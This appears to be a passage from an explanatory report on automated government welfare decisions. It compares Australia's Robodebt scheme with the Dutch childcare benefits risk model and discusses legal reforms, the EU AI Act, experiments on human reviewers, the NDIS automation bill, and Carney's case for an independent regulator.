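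The later Robodebt cases are harder because, by the time of Amato's debt in 2018, an officer formally made the decision. That would have satisfied *Pintarich*, but under Article 22 much would depend on what the officer actually did. European data protection authorities advise that the review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. An officer who had to accept the averaged figure after two unanswered phone calls would probably not meet that standard.

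The SCHUFA ruling fits the Dutch score less well than it first appears. A poor SCHUFA score almost always led to a refusal, but Dutch officials did not see the score and often left the benefit unchanged or raised it, so they were not simply acting on the score.

But selection also delayed the first payment on a new application. A family with a childcare bill due could well have found the delay significant, and no official considered whether to impose it on that family in particular. If the delay is the relevant decision, it was based almost solely on the score.

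Carney argues that people should not be able to appeal against a tool that only helps an agency choose whom to investigate. In his view, the tool does no more harm than a human investigator does by choosing a case, though a regulator should still check it for bias. This rule is reasonable when selection has no effect until an official finds something, but it fits the Dutch model poorly because selection itself delayed payments. He also states that predictions of suspicion do not count as decisions in EU law, which seems too broad after SCHUFA.

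### How far Australian reform has got

In 2023, the Royal Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It wanted that body to examine fairness, bias and ease of use as well as the technology.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) accepted all 56 recommendations that November, at least in principle, and committed the government to developing the framework. The attorney-general's department published a consultation paper a year later and received just over 40 submissions before the consultation closed in January 2025. According to Carney, the government did not return to the subject until July 2026.

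The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, announced in July, promised to "develop a framework" for federal agencies but gave no timetable. Fraser, a law academic at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended such a framework three years earlier.

| What the Royal Commission recommended | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| One legal framework for automation | Promised, but still under consultation in September |
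| A clear path to review | A new tribunal with stronger powers since October 2024 |
| Plain-language explanations on departmental websites | Patchy, with a new disclosure duty from 10 December |
| Business rules and algorithms open to expert scrutiny | No general right of access |
| A body to monitor and audit the systems | No dedicated body with clear powers of enforcement |

The disclosure duty, added by a change to the Privacy Act, requires organisations to state in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision, so it could include some scoring tools that *Bond* would exclude. Agencies must disclose that they use a program, but not how it works. Under this rule, a Robodebt recipient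 might have learned that DHS used a computer program, but not that the program averaged her wages.

The new Administrative Review Tribunal can publish important social security rulings and refer recurring problems to ministers and to the Administrative Review Council, which oversees the review system. These powers prevent the government from keeping adverse rulings quiet the way DHS did. The tribunal has already used its referral power, after a 2024 ruling on how Centrelink allocated earnings to fortnights. The council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry, although the department had suspended recovery of the affected debts.

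Few people reach the tribunal. Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts was appealed there, or roughly 400 out of 794,000. A better tribunal helps those who appeal, but it may be slow to notice an error that few people appeal against.

The independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions and give officials the power to override them, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman would oversee a public register of systems. At least 23 agencies were using automated decision-making, but only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites. The government is developing its own framework, so it is unlikely to support the bill. In late November, OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*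 (2026) showed no progress since the day the bill was introduced.

### A law changed and the computer did not

Australia's penalties for unemployed people show why an audit body might matter. The "targeted compliance framework" suspends or cancels payments when people do not meet requirements such as attending appointments. In April 2022, parliament changed the law so that officials could choose whether to cancel a payment, instead of being required to, but the automated system kept cancelling payments as before.

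The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the employment department in August 2025 for this failure, and for taking ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. Carney notes that the tribunal had not detected or referred the problem. Under a rule like section 6A, each cancellation would still have counted as somebody's decision. But the law now required someone to consider whether to cancel, and the software did not do that.

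The department promised in December 2025 that public servants would always be involved in these sanctions. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that some of the most severe penalties were due to resume in late October 2026. The department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making.

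### Dutch and European safeguards

In December 2022, the Dutch government opened a public register in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Registration was voluntary at first. Had the register existed earlier, an honest entry for the risk classification model could have revealed the citizenship indicator to journalists and the data protection authority years sooner. It would have helped individual parents less, because a general description does not explain why the model selected a particular parent or which invoice an official thought was missing.

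Changes to administrative law deal with that later stage. In February 2022, the Council of State adopted a fuller proportionality test, under which judges can examine whether a decision is suitable, necessary and balanced. The government has also been working on a bill to strengthen citizens' protection under the general administrative law act. The new test applies regardless of how the office chose the file. Together with the hardship clause and the end of the all-or-nothing rule, it probably does more for someone in the childcare parents' position than a rule about algorithms would.

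The EU's AI Act covers the systems more directly. It classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Agencies will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. People affected by certain decisions will have a right to an explanation.

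When parliament and the member states adopted the act in 2024, they set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start for this group of systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

The Dutch model would probably count as AI under the act because it had learned its weights from past cases. The OCI followed rules that people had written, and the act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out such rules automatically. A European agency could therefore build something close to Robodebt without falling under the act's high-risk rules, although the GDPR and ordinary administrative law would still apply. Maarten Bouwmeester, a Dutch legal scholar whom Carney cites, similarly criticises risk-based regulation of AI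 for missing important automated systems.

Carney also objects to sorting welfare systems by risk at all. Centrelink's error in allocating earnings was often only a few dollars a fortnight, so an official might have rated the calculation as low-risk. But the error affected at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments, and the amounts built up over long periods.

### Does a human reviewer help?

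Many proposals rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves the computer's output. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* reports that evidence to a Senate inquiry broadly supported this, especially for decisions that can seriously affect someone. One witness, the computer scientist Anton van den Hengel, stressed that people are biased too and that a machine's bias can be easier to measure.

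*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports the most relevant experiments, which took place in the Netherlands. They tested whether reviewers show automation bias, which means relying too much on a computer despite warning signs, or selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants made a hypothetical decision after receiving a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that cast doubt on it.

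| Study | Participants | Automation bias | Selective adherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 605 | Not found | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | Not found | Found, for algorithm and expert alike |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | Not found | Not found |

These results count against the idea that officials automatically defer to a computer. But the studies compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so a reviewer who follows both too easily would show no automation bias but still miss the errors.

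The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal became major news. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made them more alert to discrimination, which would explain why the stereotype effect disappeared. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal. If the explanation is right, the effect could return as memories of the scandal fade.

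More recent evidence is less encouraging. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The participants were not benefits officials, but their task was similar to reviewing a selected file, because each person saw individual recommendations and not the pattern across thousands.

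Almost any caseworker faces that limit. A Dutch official who reviewed a single mother's file could not tell from it that the model selected single mothers unusually often. Detecting that pattern requires statistics on all the selections, so this is a job for an auditor.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. It warned that human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift blame to the person overseeing it. It proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the oversight would work.

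The two scandals support part of this argument, since officials handled the Robodebt cases of 2015 and reviewed the Dutch model's selections. But officers in the older Centrelink process usually did better because they could get payroll records from employers. Reviewers are most useful when they can get new evidence and have the time and authority to act on it.

### The disability insurance dispute

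The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. In 2026 the government proposed changes to the scheme as part of an effort to save A$37.8 billion by the end of the decade. The changes included a power to automate decisions.

As introduced, the bill expressly covered decisions that involve discretion and evaluative judgment. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) warned that a computer could therefore decide what support a person needed and whether they got funding. Unlike arithmetic, such questions have no single right answer. The bill required the government to issue guidance on the process but did not specify what it had to contain.

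The Human Technology Institute (2026) thought the bill's notice and transparency rules were minor safeguards, and that the bill weakened more basic protections for human discretion and oversight. People with Disability Australia (*National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026) asked parliament to ban automated decisions altogether.

The government replied in its explanatory memorandum, which Carney quotes, that it aimed to automate "specific administrative actions in a safe, consistent and transparent way". It said this would preserve "the important role of a human delegate" and people's right to review. People would have to be told by letter when a computer program had taken the action.

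Some of this work could reasonably be automated. A program can check a date of birth or renew an uncontroversial payment faster than an official, and long waits also harm people with disabilities. But the government's reply was weak because it described how officials intended to use the power, while the bill's wording allowed much more. Robodebt's designers had also told ministers that they would not change how income was assessed.

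A notice that a computer made the decision would be useful only if the person could find out what was wrong with the decision. Suppose a man needs 20 hours of help a week, but a program funds only 10 because that is the average need for people with his diagnosis. He cannot explain why the average does not fit him unless he knows that the program used it.

The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 12 on 18 August, hours after the government unveiled 63 amendments, according to InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026). One amendment gave people who need constant care a right to appeal against certain ministerial decisions. Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026) reports that the bill became law two days later. The criticisms from May and June concerned the original text, so some may not apply to the final act.

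For most of a year, an algorithm determined older people's aged care funding and officials could not correct its mistakes, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). After complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only where a result was "clearly incorrect". Chaney was arguing for her own bill, but the case shows that a right to human review needs to include the power to change the decision.

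### Why Carney thinks legal safeguards are not enough

Carney tests the Australian reforms by imagining a new scheme that is like Robodebt in every way except that it is lawful. If it calculated badly, recipients could not rely on the courts to stop it as they had stopped Robodebt. They would have to find out how it worked, appeal one by one, and hope that the department applied the results to everyone else.

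He accepts that the reforms have improved an individual's chances on appeal, but objects that they do not change the reasons governments adopt such schemes. Cabinet's budget process requires departments to find savings. As the researcher Jacob Priergaard points out, DHS could not change welfare policy, which belonged to another department, so it could save money mainly by running its services more cheaply or by increasing compliance checks. Both options made automated debt recovery attractive.

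The same pressure weakens safeguards at the design stage. Services Australia has promised to consult the people who will use its systems, but governments keep large budget measures secret until they announce them, and by then they have already counted the savings. Carney suggests starting with a real trial and having the finance department accept in advance that the savings may shrink.

Carney's argument is better at explaining why Robodebt was attractive than at predicting what future governments will do. The department suspended debt recovery fairly promptly after the 2024 ruling on allocating earnings, which suggests that officials had learned something. The slow response to the unlawful jobseeker cancellations suggests otherwise.

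He mainly proposes a regulator that could enforce rules on automated welfare systems without waiting for complaints, and full public access to the systems' algorithms. This would help because few people appeal and individual reviewers cannot see patterns across cases. But the regulator would also depend on the government for money and powers, and might leave those powers unused, as the Ombudsman did in 2017. It would be more likely to succeed if the law required it to test systems before agencies used them at full scale and to publish the results.
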